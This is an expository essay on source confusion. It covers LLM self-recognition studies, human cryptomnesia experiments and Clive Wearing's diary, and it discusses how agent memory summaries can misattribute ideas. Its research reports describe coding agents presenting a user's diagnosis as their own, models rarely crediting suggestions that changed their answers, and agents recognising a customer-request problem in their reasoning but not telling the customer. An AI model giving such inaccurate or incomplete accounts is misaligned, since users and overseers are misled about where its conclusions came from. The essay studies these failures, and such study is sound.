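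The models' written reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with a few famous names. GLM-4.5 also often misidentified itself, answering "Claude" half the time when asked who it was, and it labeled nearly half of all the texts as its own. The other models could name their own family, so mistaken identity doesn't explain their failures. Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

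### What changes from one test to another

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier studies had conflicting results. They tested up to 21 models from seven providers on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and varied how they presented the text. Models did better when they picked their own text from a pair than when they judged a single text, where their accuracy was close to chance. They also did better when the text appeared inside a user's message than when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn.

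Much of the success with pairs came from judging quality. Models tended to claim whichever text they rated as better. They were therefore nearly perfect against weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. When the researchers changed the question from "which did you write?" to "which is better?", the two sets of results were closely related, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of text. (An R² of 1 would mean that one predicts the other exactly.)

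Quality isn't the whole explanation. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its own text against that of an equally strong model, as measured by a public leaderboard. When pairs of texts appeared in a user's message, the estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin. When single texts were presented as the model's own turns, all the estimates were within five percentage points of chance.

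A model can have information about whether it wrote a text even when its answers are near chance. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3) one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written it. Average accuracy ranged from 39% to 49%, where chance was 50%. The researchers then used labelled examples to find patterns in the models' final-layer activations that separated their own text from text by people and other models. Using those patterns to correct the answers raised accuracy to 83% for Qwen3, 66% for Llama and 88% for the DeepSeek model.

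Zhou and colleagues' results show that information distinguishing one author's text from another's reached the final layer, but the model may never have connected that information with itself. They draw the stronger conclusion that the models are aware of their own text but fail to express this awareness. However, any good representation of a text will preserve features of its style, and a classifier with labelled examples can learn which features belong to which author. The activations also separated human text from ChatGPT's when the model was only reading the texts.

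St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on examples with the correct answers, which improved the models' ability to recognize their own text. The improvement generally carried over to formats that weren't in the training data. The fine-tuning also made the models prefer their own text when judging quality.

### Output entropy

All these tests ask the model a question. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, instead measured how a model's predictions change when it reads its own text. They used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its bets on the next token:

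$$E = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible token v. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, and about 0.69 when it splits its prediction evenly between two tokens.

Five models answered the same 20 prompts: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. The researchers fed every answer to every model, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Since every model both wrote and read answers, the result can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable text. G. and Lindsey report entropy three to four times lower when a model continues its own output than when it reads other text.

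The effect depends on post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The version of Llama without post-training had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. The effect was also missing in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

The role label also matters, at least early in post-training. G. and Lindsey compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in post-training. After the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, entropy was lower on its own text only when that text carried the assistant label. After the second stage, which uses preferences between answers, the effect appeared under the user label and with no label. A fully trained model may therefore respond differently to its own note than to other text, even when the note is labeled as someone else's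 message.

Part of the mechanism is surprise. If S is the surprise of the token the model has just read (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token), then the change in entropy roughly follows

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} \approx a\,\frac{S - E}{E} + \beta$$

Tokens that are more surprising than expected raise the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next prediction. The coefficient for this effect, a, was similar in every condition, but β was strongly negative in chat format and near 0 elsewhere, so in a chat entropy tends to fall even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. Altering the model's internal representation of surprise moved entropy in the same direction. A model's own text rarely surprises it, which helps keep entropy low.

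This response is different from knowing who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the opening of its answer, and it could often tell. It appeared to do this by comparing the opening with a plan it had formed while reading the question. Replacing the stored activations for the question was enough to reverse its judgment, and the part of the change related to entropy and surprise had no effect. So the model used different mechanisms to react to its own text and to report on it, and the plan it used for the report would be lost in a reset.

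### The default assistant as a reference point

A follow-up study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written one-sentence summaries of news articles. With no special instructions, the model assigned a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries and close to 0 to having written human ones. This is far better than the near-chance results on single texts, although distinguishing a model's text from a human's is also an easier comparison.

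The result changed when G. told the model to write in character. The unmodified model's probability of identifying a summary as its own was 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The same weights had produced both, but the model recognised the voice of the default assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

Across 22 characters, the entropy gap predicted these claims well:

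$$\Delta E_p = E_{\text{assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - E_p(\text{text}_p)$$

The entropy gap is the model's entropy on a character's text when it reads as the assistant, minus its entropy on the same text when it reads as that character. The larger the gap, the less often the model claimed the text (r = −0.81). Low entropy alone was not enough for the model to claim a text. It correctly denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it read with very low entropy because it had memorised them.

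When the model judged in character, one character could claim another's text much more readily than the reverse. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's text as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was how much more easily the model read the text in character than as the default assistant. G. suggests that the model in effect weighs whether its current character or the assistant wrote the text, but did not test this directly.

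G. also changed the model's answers without changing the text. Altering activations related to entropy throughout the prompt made the model label either nearly every summary as its own, including human ones, or almost none. Altering them only in the instructions before the summary also raised its attribution of human text to itself from 0.16 to 0.71. This resembles shifting a person's criterion, so what an agent reads before a note might affect whether it treats the note as its own.

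### What this means for an inherited note

A resumed agent usually faces the harder version of these tests. It has one note and no other text to compare it with, and the other likely author is often another capable model rather than a human. If it judges by quality, it will tend to accept a stronger model's polished note as its own and reject a hurried note that it did write. The persona results suggest a similar risk for notes in an unusual style, such as a terse checklist that an earlier session wrote under different instructions, though none of these studies tested that case.

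A real progress log may also mix the agent's sentences with a user's requirement and several lines of test output, and G. and Lindsey did not test the entropy effect when a model's own text alternates with other material. They also point out that their models were well behind the frontier. Larger models showed a stronger entropy effect, and St. Amand and colleagues found that more capable models generally recognised their own text better, partly because they judged by quality. Newer models may therefore do better than these results suggest, but getting better at recognising its own style still won't help a model tell its own earlier session from another copy's.

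## Cryptomnesia: taking another's idea for one's own

People also mistake other people's work for their own, and one such case reached a federal court in New York. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970) has almost the same tune and harmony as "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then repeat another, with the same grace note in the same place. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) ruled that Harrison had infringed the copyright but had not copied on purpose. He concluded that Harrison had tried out combinations of notes until he found one that pleased him because it had already worked "in a song his conscious mind did not remember".

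Harrison could not say where the notes had come from. He agreed that Billy Preston, who made the first recording of the song, might have come up with the opening phrase in the studio, but Harrison thought he might also have sung it himself in a dressing room a week earlier. Owen had no direct evidence of what went on in Harrison's mind. He relied on Harrison's knowledge of the older song, which had been a hit in England, and on how unlikely a coincidence was. Harrison's expert witness had never come across that sequence of phrases anywhere else.

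Cryptomnesia takes two forms. In one, a person fails to recognise an old idea and offers it as new, as Harrison did. In the other, the person recognises the idea but gets its source wrong, like a committee member who remembers proposing a colleague's plan. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of experiments, describes source monitoring as the most plausible explanation of cryptomnesia.

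### The standard experiment

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied both forms in the laboratory in 1989. Groups of four people took turns naming members of categories such as sports, musical instruments and four-legged animals, until each person had given four examples in each of four categories. Each person then tried to write down their own 16 examples. Finally, they wrote down four new examples for each category, trying to avoid any the group had already given. Most later experiments use the same three stages, which researchers call generation, recall-own and generate-new.

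When recalling their own examples, 75% of participants included at least one of somebody else's, according to the *Wall Street Journal* excerpt from SMU, the Dallas university where Brown taught. When asked for new examples, 71% repeated something another member had said, usually the member who had spoken just before them. Only 8% repeated an example of their own. Participants had heard three times as many examples as they had given, but that does not fully explain the gap.

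These percentages count everyone who slipped at least once in 16 answers, so they make the error look more common than it is. Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, put the rate at about 3% to 9% of the time. The two sets of figures are compatible. If each answer has an 8% chance of being someone else's, the share of people who make at least one error in 16 answers is

$$1 - 0.92^{16} \approx 0.74$$

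Some of these errors would happen even if nobody confused the source. A participant who has forgotten their fourth animal might guess "horse", which counts as plagiarism if someone else in the group said it. If they guess at random from 40 familiar animals, and the other three people named 12 of those, three guesses in ten will look like plagiarism. The rates are therefore hard to interpret without a chance baseline. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that Brown and Murphy found more plagiarism than chance would produce at every stage, with the highest rate, 9%, in the generate-new stage.

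Brown and Murphy also required a fixed number of answers, which encourages guessing. Participants may have filled the last blank with a word they doubted or knew was someone else's. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, dropped this requirement and asked participants how sure they were of each answer. Participants were less confident in plagiarised answers than in correct ones, but were still very sure of many plagiarised ones. Guessing therefore explains only part of the effect, and feeling certain of an answer does little to rule out plagiarism.

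Trying harder doesn't prevent cryptomnesia. In an experiment that Elliman describes, researchers offered participants money for avoiding plagiarism. Even so, 75% took at least one of someone else's ideas when recalling their own, 92% did when generating new ones, and nobody earned the reward.

### What makes it more common

Brown and Halliday found in 1991 that plagiarism increases with time. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) gives more recent figures for pairs of people who had named members of categories together. After a day, 5.7% of the words people recalled as their own were their partner's, and after a week 13.4% were.

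How much people plagiarise also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Richard Marsh and Gordon Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in each of four letter puzzles. Participants then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

Marsh and Bower proposed that people judge an idea by a single quantity, the strength of its memory. If s is the strength, the rule has two thresholds:

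$$\text{judgement} = \begin{cases} \text{new} & s < C_{\text{old}} \\ \text{partner's} & C_{\text{old}} \le s < C_{\text{own}} \\ \text{mine} & s \ge C_{\text{own}} \end{cases}$$

People's own ideas are stronger on average, so the rule usually works. It fails when a partner's idea is unusually strong and the person claims it, or when an idea has faded so far that it seems new. The model explains both forms of cryptomnesia by how strong an idea is in memory. Marsh and Joshua Landau found support for it in 1995. Between the first and later stages, they timed how quickly participants recognised strings of letters as words, which is faster for words that are more active in memory. Participants were quicker to recognise the partner's words that they later plagiarised than those they didn't.

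Other results fit better with the idea that people look for details of the source. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999), Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found that plagiarism depended on how similar the partners were, whether participants were distracted, and the setting in which they recalled the ideas. People took more ideas from a partner of their own sex, and more when they recalled alone than with the partner present. A partner who looks and sounds different leaves a memory whose source is easier to identify. The British Psychological Society reports a later study by Hollins and colleagues in which the partner's sex no longer affected plagiarism when people listed their own and the partner's ideas together. Perhaps having to name a source for every idea made people check more carefully.

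Elliman describes experiments from 1997 in which participants plagiarised more when they had to think of new solutions under time pressure, and less when they were told to consider where each idea came from. The effect of time pressure is what one would expect if people need a slow check to correct a quick heuristic judgement.

### Improving someone else's idea

The largest known increases in cryptomnesia come from working on the other person's idea. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, had participants imagine some of a group's ideas and improve others. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, used a similar design. Groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Immediately afterwards, everyone wrote down ways to improve some of the ideas, three ways each, rated how easy it was to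 imagine others, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, 27 participants tried to recall their own ideas.

Each treatment covered 12 ideas from the other three people. On average, participants later claimed as their own 0.26 of the 12 ideas they had done nothing with (about 2%), 0.50 of those they had imagined and about 1.4 of those they had improved (about 11%). According to Perfect and Stark, improving an idea twice can produce up to 13 times as much plagiarism as leaving it alone.

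People probably claim other people's ideas after improving them because improving an idea involves the same kind of mental work as having one, and so leaves similar traces in memory. Experiments count against three other explanations, that the improved ideas are richer, better or more personal. Imagining an idea that somebody else had improved did not increase plagiarism, although the idea was just as detailed. Telling participants that judges had rated an idea highly did not make them more likely to recall it as their own. It also made no difference whether participants improved an idea for their own use or for an older adult's.

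Preston and Wegner produced a similar mistake using unrelated physical effort. In their experiment, 26 students worked on anagrams on a computer, supposedly taking turns with a partner in the next room. Each anagram stayed on the screen for four seconds before the answer appeared, and at various points the students had to squeeze a handgrip. When they squeezed during a partner's anagram and relaxed as the answer appeared, they later remembered solving 10.5% of those anagrams themselves, compared with 2.8% to 6.2% for other timings. Squeezing and then relaxing resembles the experience of solving a problem, so it seems to have made the answers feel like the students' own.

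Working on an idea does not make people more likely to offer it as new. In Perfect and Stark's first experiment, people most often offered as new the ideas they had not worked on, probably because working on the others made them easier to recognise as old. The apparent quality of an idea does affect this error. In a 1999 experiment that Elliman reports, people who heard proposals for reducing traffic accidents later offered 13% of them as new if they believed that town planners had suggested them, and 8% if they believed students had. So someone who improves a colleague's plan is at greater risk of remembering it as their own, while someone who heard a good plan in passing is at greater risk of offering it as a new idea a month later.

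### People also give their ideas away

Some researchers have taken unconscious plagiarism as evidence of a selfish memory, and one group called it "kleptomnesia". But in Brown and Murphy's procedure, people try to recall only their own ideas, so the procedure can detect when they claim someone else's idea but not when they credit their own idea to someone else. Hollins and colleagues also asked people to recall other people's ideas.

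In one of their experiments, pairs took turns naming eight examples each in eight categories. Twenty participants later tried to recall their own words, and 20 others tried to recall their partner's. They could write as many or as few words as they liked. After a week, with half of the categories still untested, the average results were as follows.

| Task | Words from the right person | Words from the wrong person | Words nobody had said | Share from the wrong person |
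|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall your own words | 17.3 | 3.25 | 2.35 | 13.4% |
| Recall your partner's words | 10.1 | 6.50 | 4.85 | 30.6% |

By this measure, people gave words away more than twice as often as they took them. Yet the difference nearly disappears with a different denominator. Instead of asking how much of a list is wrong, one can ask what became of the words that people recalled from each source:

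$$\text{own words given away} = \frac{6.50}{17.3 + 6.50} \approx 27\%$$

$$\text{partner's words taken} = \frac{3.25}{10.1 + 3.25} \approx 24\%$$

These figures combine two groups of participants, so Hollins and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 19 people recalled their own words and their partner's in two columns. After a week, they put 17% of their own words and 22% of their partner's in the wrong column, a difference that was not statistically reliable. People seem to confuse the sources without consistently favouring themselves or the other person.

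The lists are unequal mainly because people remember their own ideas better. In a final experiment, 81 participants wrote down everything that came to mind, with one column for the ideas they were trying to recall and another for everything else. Even those trying to recall their partner's words thought of more of their own words (about 41) than their partner's (about 35), so they had more wrong words to reject than people trying to recall their own.

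The externalising bias adds to this. After a week, words that nobody had said made up a similar share of what people wrote in both tasks (22% to 24%). But they made up 23.5% of the words people credited to their partner and only 11.5% of those they claimed as their own. Hollins and colleagues call the rule of thumb behind this bias "it had to be you".

When recalling their own words, participants who had thought of a new word were more likely to report it as theirs than participants who had thought of a partner's word. This also conflicts with the model that has a single scale of strength, which predicts that a new word should be even easier to reject than a partner's word because it is weaker. Participants apparently remembered details about a partner's word that showed where it came from, and they had no such details for a new word.

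The error that people make therefore depends heavily on what they are trying to recall. Someone listing their own contributions to a project will include some of a colleague's, but when listing the colleague's contributions, they will include even more of their own. Only the first list is likely to start an argument, which may be why everyday disputes make it seem that people mostly claim others' ideas. However, these experiments used words like "trousers", which nobody gains from having thought of. When credit is valuable, people may also have motives that the experiments did not test. In a 1979 study that Hollins and colleagues cite, spouses and research partners each tended to claim most of their joint work.

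### Agents that adopt a user's suggestion

Coding agents sometimes write about a user's idea as if they had thought of it themselves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *XYEval*, a study of how agents handle bad advice. One of their six task sets was SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from open-source software projects and uses each project's own tests to check whether a fix works. For each problem, a Gemini model that had seen the correct fix wrote a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the researchers used it to replace any diagnosis in the original report. They left the task and the tests unchanged, so an agent could ignore the suggestion and still succeed.

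All five models did worse with the bad advice. GPT 5.5 solved 64.0% of the problems instead of 80.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75.5% instead of 90.0%. The three Gemini models lost seven or eight percentage points each.

To study how agents described the advice, Wu and colleagues used a language model as a judge. The judge first collected every claim in which the agent indicated whose idea something was, and sorted them into first person ("I think", "my proposed fix") and third person ("the user suggested"). It then identified the claims in which the agent adopted or evaluated the misleading suggestion. The researchers applied the same procedure to runs without the suggestion, to account for mistakes by the judge and for agents that would have mentioned the same parts of the code anyway.

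When the user's suggestion was present, the rate of first-person claims about it more than doubled in both models compared. In one case, the user had blamed a function called "stack" in a data library. Gemini 3.5 Flash then wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". In another, the same model wrote of its earlier work, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", which was the user's diagnosis.

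The doubling is weaker evidence of source confusion than it may seem. An agent that has just read a suggestion will discuss it more, so claims about it should increase in both forms. The first-person claims may also include evaluations of the suggestion, such as "I think this change would be wrong". And "I think the bug is in the stack method" can mean that the agent agrees, not that it had the idea first. The remark about what the agent "initially" thought is stronger evidence, because it describes how the idea arose without mentioning the user.

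A second study, *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), took a more definite measure, whether models report that outside information changed their answer. The researchers gave eleven frontier models trivia and general-knowledge questions, each with an answer suggested by the user. Each model had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on, or "none". To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model had first answered differently, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three repeats. They excluded the remaining cases, in which the model had first given the suggested answer and then gave it in exactly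 two repeats.

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. The other two gave credit more freely, but often when it was not due:

| Model | Credited suggestions that changed the answer | Credited suggestions that did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

The signal detection measures used for human memory separate the ability to tell when credit is due from the tendency to give it. If the middle column is the hit rate (H) and the last column the false alarm rate (F), then d', which measures that ability, is about 0.17 for GPT-5 mini and about 0.86 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 mini often gives credit, but almost regardless of whether it is due. GPT-5.5 distinguishes the cases better but misses nearly half of those where credit is due. Zhou and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case and found scores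 from 0.50 (chance) to 0.66.

### Whether the agent has lost the source

All this looks like cryptomnesia, but people usually make this mistake because they have forgotten the source. Harrison no longer had "He's So Fine" in mind as a source when he wrote his song, whereas the agents in both studies had the user's message verbatim in their context and could have checked it.

Much of the first-person language could come from habit, since agents describe their work in the first person as they go and will describe a suggestion they take up in the same way. Wu and colleagues' test may have encouraged this, because its instructions required every misleading suggestion to begin with "I think", and an agent that closely repeats the user's sentence will also repeat the "I". Rewriting the suggestions as "You should change the stack method" would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

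Both studies also found that models omit from their answers things they have already stated in their reasoning. In simulated customer-service calls, Wu and colleagues found that about 92% of the time, agents recognised the problem with a customer's request in their reasoning. In 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge the user's influence while reasoning. Its accuracy about that influence was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, so the user would have learned nothing about it from the answer. A person with cryptomnesia, by contrast, has no private record of the true source.

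Narration can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues also explicitly told models to give credit when the answer would have been different without the suggestion. This didn't help much, probably because influence is harder to see than authorship. A model can find the user's suggestion by rereading the conversation, but it can only estimate what it would have answered without the suggestion.

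Models can learn to estimate whether a suggestion changed their answer. Zhou and colleagues measured which suggestions had changed the answers of four smaller open models, then trained the models on their own responses with only the final line corrected. Accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, higher than any of the frontier models. Training on user suggestions alone taught the models something fairly narrow, since it made them worse at crediting other sources, such as search results.

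Some models may also fail to look back at the conversation at all. In the word test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, most models could barely tell their own words from supplied ones, even with the whole conversation available. The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to stop a coding agent halfway through its task and ask who first suggested changing the stack method. An agent that answers "the user" has kept the source and was only narrating loosely. Neither study included this test. Until someone runs it, loose narration is the better explanation for the coding agents, because it doesn't assume they lost information that was still available to them.

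### When a summary keeps only "I think"

When an agent is loose about where an idea came from, compaction can erase the actual source. Suppose the agent with the gut feeling about the stack method runs out of context, and its summary includes the line "I think the bug is in the stack method" but not the user's message. The resumed agent reads a first-person sentence in what appears to be its own note, and will most naturally conclude that it made the diagnosis itself, perhaps after looking at the code. It is in a worse position than the participants in the experiments, who at least had a faint memory of a partner's voice.

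Working on a user's idea could make an agent more likely to mistake it for its own. In people, improving an idea leaves misleading traces of mental effort, but for an agent the cause would be an imbalance in the text. An agent that follows a user's suggestion for an hour will produce many pages about it, while the user will have written only one sentence, so a summary of the session will draw mostly on the agent's pages. Keeping the user's sentence in the summary would correct the imbalance.

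The mistake matters because it makes one opinion look like two. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user adds evidence only if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the stack method is at fault, and a diagnosis from this user is reliable enough to triple them. The agent should then be 75% confident. If it mistakes the note for its own equally reliable finding and the user later repeats the suggestion, it will triple the odds twice, to nine to one, and be 90% confident, even though both diagnoses came from the user.

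A summary can also attribute the agent's ideas to the user. If the agent guessed that the stack method was at fault and the summary records that "the user wants the stack method changed", a later session will read the guess as an instruction. This may be the more harmful mistake, since agents generally treat a user's instructions as settled and their own hypotheses as open to testing.

The results from Hollins and colleagues suggest that the wording of the summary prompt matters. An agent prompted only for what it has learned may include the user's suggestions, and if prompted only for what the user wants, it may include its own guesses. After a week, people who listed their own words and their partner's side by side credited an average of 3.6 of their own words to their partner, compared with 6.5 for people who listed only the partner's. The figures come from separate experiments with different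 people, so the comparison is rough, and an agent might behave differently. But separate headings for the user's ideas and the agent's would be easy to add, and an agent writing the summary can still check what it puts under each against the user's message.

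## Disowning one's own past entries

People who credit their own idea to someone else are usually relying on memory alone, but people can also reject their own work with the written record in front of them. The best-known example is Clive Wearing, an English musician who filled volumes of his diary with entries announcing that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier ones.

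### Clive Wearing's diary

Wearing was a choral conductor and an authority on Renaissance music. In March 1985, when he was in his mid-forties, a herpes virus infected his brain. His wife Deborah says in Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) that it began with a headache, which local doctors took for flu. On the fifth day he no longer knew her name or his own address. *The Abyss*, by the neurologist Sacks (2007), reports that the illness left him with a memory span of seconds and erased nearly all memory of his earlier life. Unlike K.C., who kept most of his general knowledge, Wearing also lost much of his (Wilson and Wearing, 1995, *Prisoner of Consciousness*). He could still read music, play the organ and conduct.

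The diary started as a memory aid. Deborah and the hospital staff put it by Wearing's bed and wrote the first entries, telling him that he was in St Mary's Hospital, Paddington. Then they encouraged him to write in it. His own entries recorded little except the time and that he was awake. Sacks quotes three from one afternoon, in which he described himself as "properly awake" at 2:10, "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. In another entry, he wrote that he woke at 9:40 p.m. "for the first time, despite my previous claims". He later crossed that out and wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10:35.

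Deborah described the routine in a 1998 film, available from the textbook publisher Macmillan. Wearing would write that he was awake for the first time at 10:50, notice the same claim in the entry for 10:48, and decide that he had not been properly awake then. He would cross out the old entry and underline the new one. When Sacks visited in 2005, Wearing had filled scores of volumes and kept the current one beside his washstand.

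### What he denied

In a conversation from a 1986 documentary, which Radiolab replays, Wearing acknowledged an entry as his own, although popular accounts sometimes say that he did not recognise the entries as his. Deborah showed him an odd entry and asked whether he had written it, and he said he had no consciousness of it. She asked whether it was his handwriting. "Yes it is," he answered, "but I know nothing about it at all." When she asked how it had got there, he said, "I did it." Moments later he angrily insisted that he had never seen the book.

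*Clive Wearing* (Lowes, 2012), a student magazine article, gives a similar account. It says that Wearing recognised the handwriting but was adamant that he had been unconscious when he wrote. In the 1998 film, Deborah imitates him saying of an old entry, "That wasn't me", and then, "That wasn't proper awakeness". He seems to have been denying that he was properly awake, rather than that he wrote the entry. The best evidence is still one short conversation from about a year into his illness, and he may have answered differently on other days.

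A reader who disowns an entry may be denying that they wrote it, that they knew they were writing it or meant it, or that it is true. Different evidence is relevant to each denial.

| What the reader denies | Example | Evidence against the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "I didn't write this." | Matching handwriting, or a log of who saved the file |
| Awareness or intent | "I wrote it, but I wasn't awake", or "I didn't mean it" | Signs of thought, such as the correct time or a reason |
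| Truth | "I meant it, but it's wrong." | Whatever shows that the claim is correct |

People can make any of these denials without the others. Someone who signs a form without reading it may admit to the signature but deny agreeing to the terms. Someone who finds an old prediction may accept that they wrote it and meant it, but say it was wrong. Wearing accepted that he had written the entries but denied being aware at the time. Deborah says he looked at his watch before writing, which suggests he was conscious.

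He also denied that the entries were true. The 10:48 entry, which said he was awake for the first time, was false because he had been awake before. But he rejected it because he thought he had not been awake at 10:48 at all. His new entry made the same false claim, and he would later cross it out too. A page of crossed-out awakenings was good evidence that he had been awake all morning, but he read each entry as a separate mistake.

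Awareness is not part of the comparison for an agent, but intent still matters. The agent from the first example may correctly judge that it wrote "the payment tests pass" without knowing whether it meant this as a result, a goal or the heading of a list it never filled in.

### An inference from missing memory

Wearing's denial makes sense as an argument:

1. If I had been awake at 10:48, I would remember it now, at 10:50.
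2. I remember nothing from 10:48.
3. So I was not awake at 10:48.

His reasoning was valid, and he was right that he remembered nothing. The weak premise was that he would have remembered writing the entries. This is true of most people and was true of him until he fell ill. People rely on a similar expectation when they attribute a familiar word to someone else because they don't remember saying it.

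Probabilities show how much depends on this premise. Let A mean that he was awake at 10:48 and N that he has no memory of it. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid N)}{P(\text{not } A \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid A)}{P(N \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how likely the blank in memory is if the person was awake with how likely it is if he wasn't. For a healthy person, the fraction is close to 0 because people rarely forget everything from two minutes ago. A blank is therefore strong evidence that he was unconscious. Wearing would remember nothing in either case, so for him the fraction is about 1 and the blank is no evidence. Only the other evidence, including a timed entry in his own handwriting, bears on whether he was awake.

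Wearing could accept that he had done something he didn't remember. In the 1998 film, he says that he has only been able to see since he sat down, but that he doesn't remember sitting down. He evidently inferred it from being in a chair, much as he inferred from the handwriting that he had written in the diary. When the interviewer asked what month it was, he looked out of the window and guessed March or April, and was right about April. He could reason sensibly from what was in front of him, but he would not conclude that he had been conscious earlier.

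He may have meant something unusual by "conscious". In the 1986 conversation, Deborah told him that he had been conscious but that his brain had not stored the experience. He disagreed, because being conscious meant being "actually connected with it". If a person has to stay connected with an experience for it to count as conscious, his denial was more an odd use of the word than a false belief. But he also said he had been blind and deaf the whole time, which is false by any ordinary definition unless he was speaking figuratively.

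Deborah Wearing thinks that, at least by 1998, her husband Clive was using waking up as an analogy for having no memory. Clinicians took him more literally. Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur (1995), in *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis*, attribute his belief that he had just woken up, which had lasted more than nine years, to a delusion and not to his amnesia. The question was still open in 2008, when *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* listed delusion, impaired consciousness and a coping strategy as alternatives in its subtitle.

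The nine years that Wearing's belief lasted are weak evidence of a delusion, because he forgot each correction within about a minute. Most people remember being corrected, so keeping a false belief that long would be stronger evidence in them. Wearing's refusal to accept Deborah's explanation while she was still giving it is better evidence, because he had not yet had time to forget it.

Sacks recounts an episode from Deborah's memoir, early in the illness, that shows the same resistance. Wearing held a chocolate in one palm and kept covering and uncovering it with the other hand. He could feel that it had not moved, but each time he lifted his hand it looked to him like a new chocolate. When Deborah told him it was the same one, he said it had changed and told her to look. Sacks suggests that Wearing's perceptions vanished so quickly that he had almost no time to think. If so, he may never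 have reasoned in steps, and the three lines above describe what would justify his conclusion better than they describe how he reached it.

### How typical he is

Other people with severe amnesia have a similar gap in memory, but most do not conclude that they have just woken up. Sacks writes that they work out what they must have been doing from clues such as an empty coffee cup, the faces of people who have heard the same remark six times, or diary entries in their own handwriting. Their guesses are usually plausible. Some run much of their lives from notebooks, and William accepts each morning the information on his phone about the missing years.

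The neuroscientist Larry Squire told Sacks that Wearing's case was unique because of its pattern of brain damage. He thought frontal lobe damage, on top of the damage that causes amnesia, might begin to explain it. Sacks also suspected frontal damage, because Wearing joked and punned compulsively. Such damage would fit the source monitoring framework, which links frontal regions to evaluating what comes to mind. Someone who has lost both the memories and some of the ability to question a first impression is likely to make different mistakes from someone who has lost only the memories.

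Other people have also felt that they had just woken up. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* describes two men and a woman in Toulouse, aged 45 to 54, who had amnesia from autoimmune encephalitis, a brain inflammation caused by the body's own immune system. One of the men said he felt as if he had just woken up and everything he perceived was new. The other felt as if he were waking from a three-minute nap. The woman felt that she was "re-existing".

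Both men found the feeling strange, while the woman, like Wearing, did not seem to question it. The men's reaction suggests that a person can feel newly awake without believing it. The paper does not describe any of them rejecting something they had written, so Wearing's case remains the main evidence on how the feeling affects a person's view of their own records.

The researchers know of no reports of sudden feelings of waking from people with transient global amnesia, a severe but temporary memory loss in which patients keep asking where they are. People with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that usually follows a vitamin deficiency, don't typically report them either. H.M. often described his state as "like waking from a dream", but the records don't show whether he had these sudden feelings. The researchers conclude that memory loss alone may not be enough to cause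 them, although they allow that doctors may have overlooked them in other patients.

Wearing is therefore a poor model for amnesia in general. Amnesia explains why he did not remember writing the entries, but not why he trusted his lack of memory over the evidence on the page.

### Diaries that read like a stranger's

People with ordinary memories can also find their own writing unfamiliar. In *Adults’ Memories of Long-past Events*, Lindsay and Read describe two studies from the late 1990s, for which they recruited people who had once kept a diary through newspaper advertisements. One had 19 participants in Bangor, Wales, whose diaries were 28 years old on average. The other had 17 in Victoria, Canada, whose diaries averaged 19 years old. The oldest dated back 60 years.

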